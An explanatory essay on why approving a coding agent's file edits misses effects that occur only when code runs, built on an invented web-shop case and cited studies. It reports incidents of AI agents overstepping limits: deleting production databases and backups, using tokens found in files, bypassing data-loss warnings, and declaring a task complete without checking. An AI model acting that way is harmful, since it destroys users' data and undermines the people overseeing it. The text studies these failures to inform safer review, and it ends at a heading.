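# Why approving a coding agent's edits misses effects that occur only when the code runs

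## What an approval prompt shows and what a running program does

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a programming task. A developer asks in ordinary English for, say, a search box on a web page, and the agent reads the project, changes the code and runs programs to check whether the change works. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Because an agent can also break a project this way, many of these products have a mode in which a person must review and accept each edit before the agent can change a file.

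Reviewing an agent's edits can miss harm that occurs only when the agent runs a program. The program may load settings already on the machine and then act on the outside world, for example by sending email or charging a card. A reviewer can judge every changed line correctly and still not foresee these effects, because they don't appear in the text of any change.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Willison's *How coding agents work* uses a toy example to explain how that text leads to action. The model's instructions include the name of a function that looks up the weather and a format for requesting it. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a request in that format. Ordinary software around the model finds the request, calls the function and adds the result (61°, partly cloudy) to the model's next input. Functions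 made available this way are called tools, and a request for one is a tool call. The software around the model, called the *harness*, carries out the tool calls and applies the permission rules.

A coding agent works in a loop, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) sets out as an algorithm. The harness sends the model the session history and a list of tools. If the reply contains no tool call, it is the final answer and the loop stops. Otherwise the harness executes the calls, appends their output to the history and queries the model again. In an example from *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the model requests the "shell" tool with the command `cat README.md`, Codex runs it, and the next query includes the file's contents. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

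Permission checks come between the request and its execution. *Agentic Much?* (2026) lists asking the user about sensitive tools as an optional step of the loop. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) supports putting a check there because the harness, which performs the effects that the model only proposes, is the natural place to govern them.

That holds for effects the harness performs itself, but often the harness only starts another program. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, separates three layers (model, harness, operating system) and lists six processes that one short request to Codex can set off, including a text search, a type checker and two test runs. The harness can read what such a process prints and can kill the process, but it does not carry out the process's actions and may have no record of them.

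### An edit and a command

A file edit fully specifies the change it will make to the file. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes Claude Code's edit tool as exact string replacement, in which each call gives an old string and the new one that will replace it. If the old string occurs more than once, the call must either include more of the surrounding text or request a change to every occurrence. The harness can therefore work out what the file will look like before writing to disk. It shows the result as a *diff*, a listing of the lines that the edit adds, removes or changes. *Edit approval* is the rule that a file change takes effect only after someone has accepted its diff. This guarantee about the file is hard to improve on, because the reviewer reads exactly what the tool will write.

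A shell command is a line of text that names a program to run, sometimes with a few arguments. *Command approval* is the rule that a command runs only after a person or a model accepts this text. The text does not contain the program's code or anything else the program will read when it starts.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness to test its parts separately, and their paper, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, reproduces the tool descriptions they gave the models. According to the edit tool's description, the user sees the diff before the harness applies it, and the tool's only side effects are writing the new content and recording the file as changed. The shell tool's list of side effects begins with "anything the command does" and includes network calls and package installs. The harness does not track which files a command touched, so the advice is to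 run `git status` afterwards, which lists changed files in a project that uses Git for version control. It does not show other effects, such as emails the program sent.

Approval modes tend to treat edits and shell commands alike, even though the person approving them has very different amounts of information about each. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a company's in-house agent whose approval mode requires a person to confirm each edit and each shell command, but not file reads.

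Some commands show their effects about as clearly as an edit does. For example, `ls` lists a directory, and `rm notes.txt` deletes the file it names. But a command that runs the project's code, or somebody else's, doesn't show what that code will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine in a prompt, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The study is about damage to files, and the same reasoning applies to anything the script sends over a network.

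A *run-time effect* is anything a program changes or sends while it runs. An *outbound effect* is a run-time effect that leaves the machine, such as an email, a payment or a write to a remote database.

npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript, and developers commonly use the command `npm start` to start a web application on their own machine. According to npm's documentation, the command runs whatever the "start" entry in the project's `package.json` file contains. If there is no such entry, npm runs `node server.js`. That fallback is a *default*, the value a program uses when nobody has set one. Because of defaults, what a program does can depend on a line missing from a settings file, and a missing line is easy to overlook.

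### The shop example

In this invented example, a small web shop lets customers leave an address if they want to hear when a sold-out product returns. Each time a product comes back, the stock system queues a notice for each of these customers, but nobody wrote the code that sends the notices, so they have piled up. A developer has a recent copy of the shop's database on her laptop, with 4,200 notices waiting in the queue. She asks a coding agent to add a "back in stock" notice.

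The agent makes three edits. It writes a template for the mail's wording and adds a queue handler, the function that takes a notice from the queue and sends it. It also adds a test that runs the handler with a stand-in for the mail system and checks that the handler picks the right template. The harness shows her each diff. She reads all three and rightly approves them, because the code is correct.

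The agent then runs `npm start` to check its work. The harness may first ask her to approve it, in a prompt containing those two words, or she may have long ago stored an *allow rule*, a pattern that lets matching commands run without a prompt. She has started the shop on this laptop hundreds of times without harm, because the queue held nothing that the old code could send.

The left side below shows part of the diff for the queue handler, and the right side shows the shop's settings loader, which the agent did not edit.

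```
APPROVED DIFF (queue handler)       UNTOUCHED FILE (settings loader)

 const handlers = {                 require("dotenv").config();
   order_shipped: sendShipped,      const env = process.env;
+  back_in_stock: sendBackInStock,  module.exports = {
 };                                   mailMode: env.MAIL_MODE || "live",
+function sendBackInStock(job) {      mailKey: env.MAIL_KEY,
+  return mailer.send(job.email,    };
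+    "back-in-stock", job.product);
+}
```

npm looks up the "start" entry and launches the shop's server. The server loads its settings. The first line of the loader reads a file named `.env`, where developers keep private settings for their own machine and which this project leaves out of version control. The developer put the shop's real mail key there some months ago while chasing a delivery problem. The file has no entry for `MAIL_MODE`, so the loader falls back on its default, and the default is "live". In any other mode the shop would print its mails on the screen.

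Next the server starts the part of the program that processes the queue. The queue holds 4,200 notices, and for the first time the program has a handler for them. The mail provider accepts the key, and the notices go out to real customers, many of them about products that have since sold out again.

The screen shows only a message that the shop is running. The agent takes this as success and reports the task complete. It may have moved on even earlier, since a harness such as Claude Code can run a development server in the background while the model does other work.

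A careful reviewer might have noticed `mailer.send` in the left-hand column and wondered where those mails would go on a laptop. To answer that, the reviewer would have needed to know about the line with "live" in it, the missing entry in `.env` and the state of the queue. The agent had changed none of these, so no diff showed them.

### What can be undone

If the developer notices a few minutes later, the edits are easy to undo, because Git has the earlier versions of the files and can restore them with one command. Many harnesses also keep their own copies. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes file edits as reversible because Claude Code saves a file's contents before changing it, but notes that this mechanism cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Even on the developer's own machine, it does not restore files that a shell command has modified,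 according to Anthropic's documentation of the feature.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, whoever acted must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The template edit meets all three. For the notices, a database backup would put all 4,200 rows back in the queue, but customers would still have received them. The paper builds a five-class scale from these conditions. The right-hand column below applies that scale to the shop.

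| Class | Criterion in Waghmare and Sufi | Case from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside | The agent reads an old mail template |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the actor can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | The agent edits the template |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | A trial order charges the developer's own card, and she refunds it for a known fee |
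| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | The mail provider suspends the account for bulk mailing, and its staff must lift the suspension |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction or another consequence that nothing can recall or compensate | The 4,200 notices reach customers |

The boundaries are less firm than a table makes them look. When Sufi checked a sample of the authors' draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. A reversible action can also become harder to reverse. In the pair's experiments with text files, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased a colleague's later edits in every trial that included such edits.

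The literature disagrees on how to classify a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) says much the same of a mistaken notification and a cancellation message. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) lists sending an email as irreversible, in line with Waghmare and Sufi. The disagreement comes mostly from what the classification is for. If an agent has already sent a wrong message and must decide what to do next, it helps to know that it can apologize. The stricter classification seems right for deciding whether a command should run at all, because a correction to 4,200 customers is a second unwanted email to each of them, and some receive it only after they have clicked through to an empty product page.

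The developer gave her attention to the edits, which she could have undone with one command, while the step that sent emails she could not recall appeared only as `npm start`. The sending might have been stopped at other points. The prompt for `npm start`, if there was one, gave the *approver* (the person, rule or model that decides on a proposed action) a chance to refuse. Later, the running program needed the operating system to read a key from a file and to open connections to the mail provider. Once the provider had delivered the messages, it was too late to stop them. Which kind of control could have stopped the sending, and when?

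## Why a diff does not determine what a program will do

Edit approval could not have stopped the mails, however carefully the developer read. The argument for this has three steps:

1. What a program does depends on its code, its settings, its environment variables (named values that a process receives from whatever starts it), stored data, the remote systems it talks to and the time.
2. A diff shows only a change to the code, or more exactly to the text of the files that the agent edited.
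3. Two machines can therefore receive the same approved diff and behave differently.

Few programmers would dispute that a diff does not determine what a program will do, but it is easy to forget that the result can depend on when the program runs. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) ran thousands of model-written programs twice each and found that some built "unique" identifiers from the clock. Rerunning these programs within the same second looked safe, but rerunning them a second later did not.

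The second step results partly from good practice. The Twelve-Factor App's *III. Config*, part of a well-known set of rules for building web applications, defines configuration as everything likely to vary between installations, including passwords and the addresses of outside services. It requires developers to keep configuration out of the code. The shop does this with its mail key, so a review of the shop's code never covers the key.

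### The argument as a function

The first step amounts to a function with six arguments:

```
effects = run(code, settings, environment, data, remote, time)
```

Approving an edit replaces `code` with a new version and leaves the other five arguments unchanged. The diff determines the effects only if the result is the same whatever values those five have, so one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. Suppose a colleague of the developer has the same three edits and the same copy of the database, but her `.env` file has one extra line.

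| Argument | Developer's laptop | Colleague's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| code | The shop with the three approved edits | The same |
| settings | `.env` has the real mail key and no `MAIL_MODE` | `.env` has the real mail key and `MAIL_MODE=screen` |
| environment | No mail variables in the shell | The same |
| data | 4,200 queued notices | The same |
| remote | The mail provider accepts the key | The same |
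| time | This afternoon | The same |
| **effects** | **4,200 emails to customers** | **4,200 notices printed on the screen** |

Other rows would work equally well as examples. If the queue is empty, nothing happens on either machine, and if the key has been revoked, the provider rejects every message.

The edits were the only thing that had changed on the developer's laptop since the last harmless start, and without them no notices would have gone out. But their effect depended on five values that she did not have in front of her. Her earlier safe starts were weak evidence that the next one would be safe, because they all ran the old code.

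Even the first argument, `code`, is mostly absent from the diff, which leaves out untouched files such as the settings loader.

### Where a setting comes from

Programs often look for a setting in several places and use the first value they find. clig.dev's *Command Line Interface Guidelines* recommend an order that starts with the most specific source. The code's default comes last. The search for `MAIL_MODE` goes as follows.

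1. **Command-line flag.** A user could type something like `--mail-mode=screen` after the command, and an approver would see it in the prompt. The shop accepts no such flag.
2. **Environment variable.** Typing `MAIL_MODE=screen npm start` sets the variable for one run, again in plain view. A variable can also come from a profile file that the shell reads at login, and then the prompt contains no sign of it. The developer's shell has neither.
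3. **`.env` file.** The loader's first line copies the entries of this file into the environment. By the usual convention, which dotenvx's *Environment Variable Precedence* describes, a variable that already exists beats the one in the file. The developer's file has no entry for `MAIL_MODE`.
4. **Configuration file.** Some programs also read settings for the user or for the whole machine. The shop has none.
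5. **Default in the code.** The loader uses "live".

The outcome depended on something missing at each of the first four steps, and a diff does not show a line that nobody ever wrote. If the developer had once written a `MAIL_MODE` line and then deleted it, the deletion would probably have left no record either, because settings kept outside version control have no history, as clig.dev points out.

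The shop's loader also falls back to "live" if the variable name is misspelled or if `MAIL_MODE=` has nothing after it, because JavaScript's `||` operator treats an empty value like a missing one. A default of "screen" would have made all these mistakes harmless, which is the idea behind the principle of fail-safe defaults.

A reviewer can't assume the usual order of precedence, either. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent in which a project's settings file overrides environment variables. In an example from Docker's documentation for Compose, a tool that starts groups of programs together, one file sets `NODE_ENV` to "test" and another sets it to "production". Compose uses "production", so a reviewer who opened only the first file would expect the wrong value.

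### The same code under two defaults

Mahmud and colleagues tested the third step of the argument almost directly by running the same programs under two transaction settings of Python's `sqlite3` database library. A transaction is a group of writes that the database saves either all together or not at all. By default, the library automatically opens a transaction before the first write. In autocommit mode, the database saves each statement immediately unless the program explicitly opens a transaction. Both modes are widely used, and the popular web framework Django uses autocommit by default.

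One of the programs refunds an order of 50 by crediting the customer and then marking the order as refunded. Suppose the server restarts between those two writes and an operator runs the job again. In the default mode, the restart discards the uncommitted credit, so the customer gets 50 in total. In autocommit mode, the first credit is already saved but the order still counts as paid, so the second run credits the customer again, for a total of 100.

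The team had ten models write 9,100 programs for 24 everyday backend tasks, each worded in up to four ways. A test harness crashed each working program just before its database, file and email calls, then re-ran it as an operator would, in both the default mode and autocommit mode. In the default mode, 1,092 working database programs were never left half-updated by a crash. In autocommit mode, at least one crash left 54% of those same programs half-updated, ranging from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

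Reading the code more closely would not reliably have helped. About one in eight of the working database programs used `with conn:`, a Python construction that most reviewers would assume opens a transaction. It does not open one in autocommit mode, and 73% of the programs that used it were safe only because they ran in the default mode.

The 54% is not a rate for software in general, because the team wrote the tasks and studied a single library. They also note that human programmers may rely on the same default. The comparison matters more here than the size of the figure. Each program was run through the same crashes twice with its text unchanged, so the difference in outcome came from the setting.

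### Defaults that agents write

The shop's `env.MAIL_MODE || "live"` is a *silent fallback*, one of ten categories that *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses to classify how an agent's code differs from a human's. In a silent fallback, the code substitutes a value for a missing or malformed input and carries on, where the human version would have raised an error or used the input as it was. The paper's examples include `x or default`, the Python equivalent of the shop's line.

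Their experiment used 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. They emptied some functions in a real project and had an agent rewrite them, keeping the original human version for comparison. An agent then attempted a second task on each version. In 12 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, it solved fewer second tasks when building on agent code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points.

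To find out why, the team looked at cases where only one of the two versions led to success. The odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high if the agent's first step changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors. That figure combines silent fallbacks with two related categories, so it doesn't show how much harm the fallbacks do alone. A language model assigned the categories, and a human check of 50 labels confirmed the relevant distinction in 48.

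Another of their results is more relevant to review. Among 262 cases where the agent's version had diverged and the second task then failed, the second edit left the divergence unchanged in 86%, so once a fallback is in the code, later diffs mostly don't touch it.

An operator may also fail to notice when a fallback takes effect. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that he runs. In one of them, a component looked for a registry file in three places, but on the live machine the file was in a fourth, so the component switched to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the log. The tests passed throughout because their sample files were where the code expected them.

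### Code from outside the project

The function's first argument, `code`, also includes code from outside the project. The shop's loader first loads `dotenv`, a third-party package, and packages load other packages.

In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each write 50 small projects in four languages. For each project they compared the packages the agent listed, the packages the package manager installed, and the packages the program loaded while it ran, which they recorded by tracing its requests to the operating system. In JavaScript the installed packages outnumbered the listed ones by 11.4 to 1 on average, and some projects listed three packages and installed more than 140. About 62% of the packages that the JavaScript programs loaded were missing from the agent's list. In Python the ratio of installed to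 listed packages was about 2. These ratios probably understate the gap, because the prompt told the agents to list indirect dependencies too. An earlier study, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), describes a Python project that listed three packages and loaded 52.

A reviewer who approves one new line in `package.json` may thus be letting in a dozen packages whose code does not appear in the diff. Until recently, these packages could run code even before anyone started the program, because npm let every dependency, direct or indirect, run its own script during installation (*npms defaults are bad*, 2026). Since version 12, npm runs these scripts only if the developer has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The change covers installation, but when `npm start` launches the shop, the packages' ordinary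 code still runs, as does the project's "prestart" script if it has one.

The effect of a harmless-looking text edit can depend on code outside the diff. In another of Wu's incidents, the agent finished a task and wrote a note saying so in a file named `HEARTBEAT.md`, a name the surrounding system reserved for a control file. Any content in that file switched on a protocol under which the model answered each message with a fixed token, which another component removed before delivery. For 13 hours, every reply to the user was empty. A complete and accurate diff of the edit would have shown a reviewer only a note about a finished task.

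### Between the approval and the run

The arguments can also change after someone has checked them. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which a program checks some state and then relies on that check after the state has changed. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the definition to agents. For example, an agent might read a calendar in one step and book a meeting in a later step, without accounting for a change that an attacker or an ordinary outside process made to the calendar in between.

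The remedies so far are modest. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on the problem. It reports that *Mind the Gap* cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% by combining three defenses, including monitoring the state for changes and merging the check and the action into one tool.

File edits are partly protected against changes made after approval, because an edit tool that works by exact replacement fails if someone has rewritten the passage it was going to replace. An approved command has no such check, because the text `npm start` stays the same even if the queue or the `.env` file has changed.

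Nobody in the shop had checked the queue at all, so the allow rule is a closer example of this problem than the diffs. If the developer stored the rule months ago, she made her judgment when the `.env` file held no real key and the code had no handler for the notices. Both facts had changed by the time the rule let the command run.

### Could a careful reviewer look everything up?

In principle, the developer could have predicted what the program would do by opening the settings loader and the `.env` file, checking her shell for the variable and counting the waiting notices. This would have taken perhaps five minutes and prevented the accident. Such a check is practical when a program has few settings and a documented order of precedence, and when the diff hints at where to look, as the call to `mailer.send` does. A reviewer who sees a new call that sends mail or charges cards has reason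 to check the settings before anyone runs the program.

Larger programs make it harder to predict from a diff what will happen when the code runs. Some have a command that prints their settings, but the output may be incomplete. Salesforce's *CLI Parameter Resolution Order* points users to `sf config list` for local configuration values, but gives flags and environment variables precedence over them.

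Even a reviewer who finds the right value may not know what the program will do. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a bug in LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common interface to many language models. Users could set how long its cache should keep an entry. The library read and stored the value but never applied it when writing to Redis, the database that held the cache. Entries expired after the default 60 seconds, even when the settings file correctly specified a different time.

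Knowing the setting also helps only someone who acts on it. Mahmud and colleagues added a sentence to some prompts stating that the database connection was in autocommit mode. For the four models they reached over the internet, the share of working database code in which a crash could leave an update half-finished in that mode fell from 54% to 25%. For the six smaller models on their own machines, it fell only from 78% to 74%. The models were writing code rather than reviewing it, but some human reviewers would probably also read "autocommit" and miss the risk from a crash.

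### Undecidability is a different problem

A more theoretical objection is that nobody should expect to predict what programs will do, because computer science has proved it impossible. This objection relies on Rice's theorem, which the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, if some programs have a given property of what programs compute and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

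The theorem concerns the results that programs compute, but the same reasoning covers effects such as sending an email. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send one. Take any program that sends no email, and add a final line that does. The new program sends an email if and only if the old one finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

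This rules out a single checker that is right about all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program does. The shop's queue handler is a few lines long, and a junior programmer could trace it by hand if given all six arguments.

Even if the theorem were false and the developer had a perfect checker, it could give her only a conditional answer from the shop's code: the program sends one mail per queued notice if `MAIL_MODE` is "live" or unset and the provider accepts the key. That answer is correct on her laptop and also on her colleague's, where no mail goes out. To predict what the program will do on her laptop, she would still need to know how `MAIL_MODE` is set there and whether the provider accepts the key. No advance in program analysis could get this information from the diff, because the diff doesn't contain it.

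A cautious analysis tool can flag every program that contains some route to `mailer.send`. But the old code already sent shipping mails, so the tool would also have flagged each of the hundreds of harmless starts before this one, and she would probably have stopped reading the warning by then.

### What edit review does catch

None of this makes reading diffs pointless. If the agent had changed the default itself, the developer would have seen it:

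```
-  mailMode: env.MAIL_MODE || "screen",
+  mailMode: env.MAIL_MODE || "live",
```

She would also have seen a mail key pasted into the code. A reviewer can use the test in The Twelve-Factor App, which is whether the team could publish the code at any moment without exposing a password. The diff also shows a changed "start" entry in `package.json` or a new dependency, even if it does not show the dependency's own code.

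Some faults in outbound effects are also visible in the code. One program in *Safe by Accident* sent an email and then recorded that it had been sent, so a crash between the two steps led to a second copy. The program also didn't use the identifier that the mail client accepts for dropping repeats, although the prompt had mentioned it. A reviewer who knows the pattern can spot both mistakes in the program without knowing anything about the machine it runs on.

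A diff lists a line only when somebody changes it, so it leaves out dangerous values that the agent keeps. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 unnoticed security flaws in agents' work and found only four in which the agent had kept an insecure value from the code it received, such as a default password or a debug switch. The shop's "live" appeared in a diff only when somebody first wrote it, and whoever approved it may well have been thinking of the production server, where "live" is the right setting.

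## Cases in which the harm came when something was run

The shop example is fictional, and no well-documented incident seems to match it in every detail. The closest incidents involve databases instead of email. In these, a project's settings pointed to a live database, and an agent performed a routine operation on it.

### Development work on a live database

One developer asked Claude Code to change a single database field and lost 87 tables. Prisma, which makes database software, cites the bug report in a post about agents. The project's `.env` file pointed at the production database, which serves real users, and nothing in the tool checked for that. Prisma adds that when a warning about data loss stops a command, the error message often includes the option that skips the warning. An agent trying to finish its task tends to use that option.

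A default played a part in the best-known incident of 2025. In July, the agent from Replit, a company whose agent builds and hosts applications, deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, and the database held records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). A Replit spokesperson, whose statement is in the AI Incident Database, said that separating the development and production databases had until then "required manual configuration by the developer". Replit now separates them automatically.

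Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this incident in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* to find out whether the shared database could have caused the loss. In their version, a user reports a broken search in a demo application during a code freeze. The tests use the same database as the live site, and the test setup recreates one of its tables, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its fix wipes 1,206 production records. The control version differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. Five models from four companies wiped the records in about half of their runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

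This case closely resembles the shop case, because the fix may be correct and the harm comes from checking it. But the test run appears in the reconstruction, not in accounts of the real incident. The result also varied with the model and the set-up. When the team ran Codex and Claude Code three times each on the same task, neither wiped anything, and both asked for permission because of the freeze.

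An agent can also check the setting that determines what a command will affect before running it. *Building an AI Trading Bot with Claude Code* (2026) is a developer's account of a bot that trades on Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange with a separate test network. After trying the bot on the test network, the developer told Claude to switch to live trading and run it. Claude opened `.env`, found `BYBIT_TESTNET=false`, and refused to restart the bot until the developer had confirmed. The developer credits a rule in the project's standing instructions that required confirmation before live orders. The same rule might not have prevented the harm at the shop, where `.env` had no mail setting and the word "live" was in another file.

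### The wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs online courses under the name DataTalks.Club. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), he describes losing the whole live course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, on the evening of February 26, 2026.

Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a record of everything it has built, and consults it to decide what to create, change or delete. The loss took four steps:

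1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any infrastructure and started to build everything again. He saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped it partway.
2. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using the command-line tool of Amazon's cloud service, AWS.
3. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the live platform, replaced the new one. He didn't notice.
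4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy` instead, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to him, and he let it go ahead.

The command deleted the live database, the automated backups, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers. AWS staff found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and they restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

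Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. But the missing state file by itself only produced duplicates. If the agent had run `terraform destroy` before unpacking the archive, it would probably have removed those duplicates, as Grigorev wanted. The same command deleted the live site because unpacking the archive had put a different state file in the folder.

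Grigorev had read those words, along with the agent's reason for them, and found nothing wrong. Terraform can list exactly what it is about to delete and wait for confirmation, but his timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. He no longer lets agents run Terraform, and now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He can do this because Terraform can produce a plan from its state file. Most programs have no similar preview, and `npm start`, for example, does not list the emails it is about to send.

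### When a name in a command points somewhere else

In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that Codex had unexpectedly deleted users' files. According to his statement, which Willison quotes, this most commonly happened when users gave Codex full access and ran it without automatic review or a *sandbox*, an operating-system restriction on which files and network addresses a process can reach. The `HOME` environment variable holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to set `HOME` to a temporary directory, then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

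Sottiaux's statement does not include the commands, but this is one way it could have happened. Many programs keep settings and caches in the folder that `HOME` names, so pointing the variable at an empty folder is a convenient way to get a clean test run. Suppose an agent changes `HOME` for one command only, then tries to clean up with a second command that deletes `$HOME`. By then the variable has its old value again, so the second command deletes the user's own documents. The approval prompt would show that the command deletes `$HOME`, but the text would be the same for either folder, because which one it refers to depends on the shell that runs the command.

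File names can mislead in a similar way. iCloud, Apple's storage service, can keep a document on its servers and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. One user of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files, asked it to reorganize some documents. It copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. Copying files before deleting them looks safe in a prompt, but it is safe only if the files have contents. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case too, and both Claude Code and Codex lost the files in all three of their runs. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make the mistake.

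### Working keys within an agent's reach

The report whose harm most resembles the shop's is also the least certain. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls* (2026), a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity describes asking it to fix some garbled text and relabel three buttons in a service that posts listings on Telegram, a messaging app. The user says they had specified that any test message must go to one internal test chat, and had set the approval mode to "Always Accept".

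According to the post, the agent read the `.env` file and printed the project's secret Telegram bot tokens on the screen. It then used them to make real requests to Telegram and tried to send messages to several chats. The user stopped the session and began replacing the tokens.

This is one person's account, without a published log, and it leaves unclear whether any message arrived. Another forum member pointed out that the date given for the incident was about a week after the user posted the account. Someone else tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. If the account is right, reading the diffs might have helped, because the agent also wrote scripts that had nothing to do with button labels, including `canary.py` and `test_bots.py`, and a reviewer could have asked what they were for. But the diffs would not have shown whether the tokens worked or who was in the chats.

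PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, lost its data without any edit. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* attributes this account to the founder, Jer Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a test copy of the service. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Analytics Insight reports that it could also be used to delete storage volumes. Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*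 reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup and rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

There was no edit to approve here. Command approval would have had a better chance of preventing the harm than with `npm start`, because the command itself was a web request asking Railway to delete a volume. An attentive approver could have refused it for that reason alone. The approver would still have needed to find out that the volume held live data and that a token made for domain names could delete it. The request would have failed if the token had been limited to domains.

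### Knight Capital's eighth server

None of this is unique to AI. For 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, the order system of Knight Capital, a large US stock broker, bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

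Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that takes a customer's order and sends smaller orders to the exchanges until it is filled. The new code replaced a function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. It also reused Power Peg's switch, so a "yes" in a certain field of an order, which had once started Power Peg, would now start the new function. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

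The seven servers handled the morning's orders correctly, but "yes" still started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting elsewhere without retesting Power Peg, so it now kept sending orders without stopping. The router sent out millions of its own orders from 212 customer orders and traded 397 million shares.

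A reviewer of the new code would have seen that it removed the old function and reused its switch for a new purpose. An experienced reviewer might have objected to reusing the switch. The change was otherwise sound, and it worked as intended on seven machines.

Undoing the change increased the losses. While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. Orders with a "yes" were still arriving, so those servers started Power Peg too. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened that morning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

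The SEC criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would not have required knowledge of the code on the eighth server. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC's announcement.

Knight had also suffered a smaller accident ten months earlier, after a weekend test. When the market opened on Monday, one of its trading desks was still generating price quotes from the test data, and it lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could fail in a similar way.

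Coding agents can cause a similar mismatch between code and the machine it runs on. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a hosting platform. The agent imported a storage package without checking whether it would run on that platform, and the service crashed. Someone reading the code could have seen the import, but not that the package was incompatible with Cloudflare.

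### What a reviewer would have seen

The table compares what a reviewer would have seen under each of the two kinds of approval. Some entries are inferences, because not every account reproduces the diff or the command.

| Case | In the diff | In the command | The deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 deleted tables | A change to one field | An update to the database's structure | `.env` held the address of the live database |
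| Replit, as Wang and colleagues rebuilt it | A repair to the search | `make test` | The tests and the live site shared a database |
| Grigorev | Nothing relevant | `terraform destroy` | The old state file had replaced the new one |
| Codex deletions | Nothing relevant | Deletion of the folder named by a variable | The value of `HOME` in that shell |
| Antigravity | Two unrelated scripts | Possibly the name of a script | `.env` held working tokens |
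| PocketOS | No edit | A request to delete a volume | The volume held live data, and the token could delete it |
| Knight Capital | New code in place of old | A copy of the new code to the servers | The eighth server still had the old code |

The diff would have given an approver much reason to stop only in the Antigravity case. The commands were more informative in the Grigorev, Codex and PocketOS cases, where an approver could at least have seen that something would be deleted, but in the reconstructed Replit case the command looked like good practice.

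### A study of 290 reports

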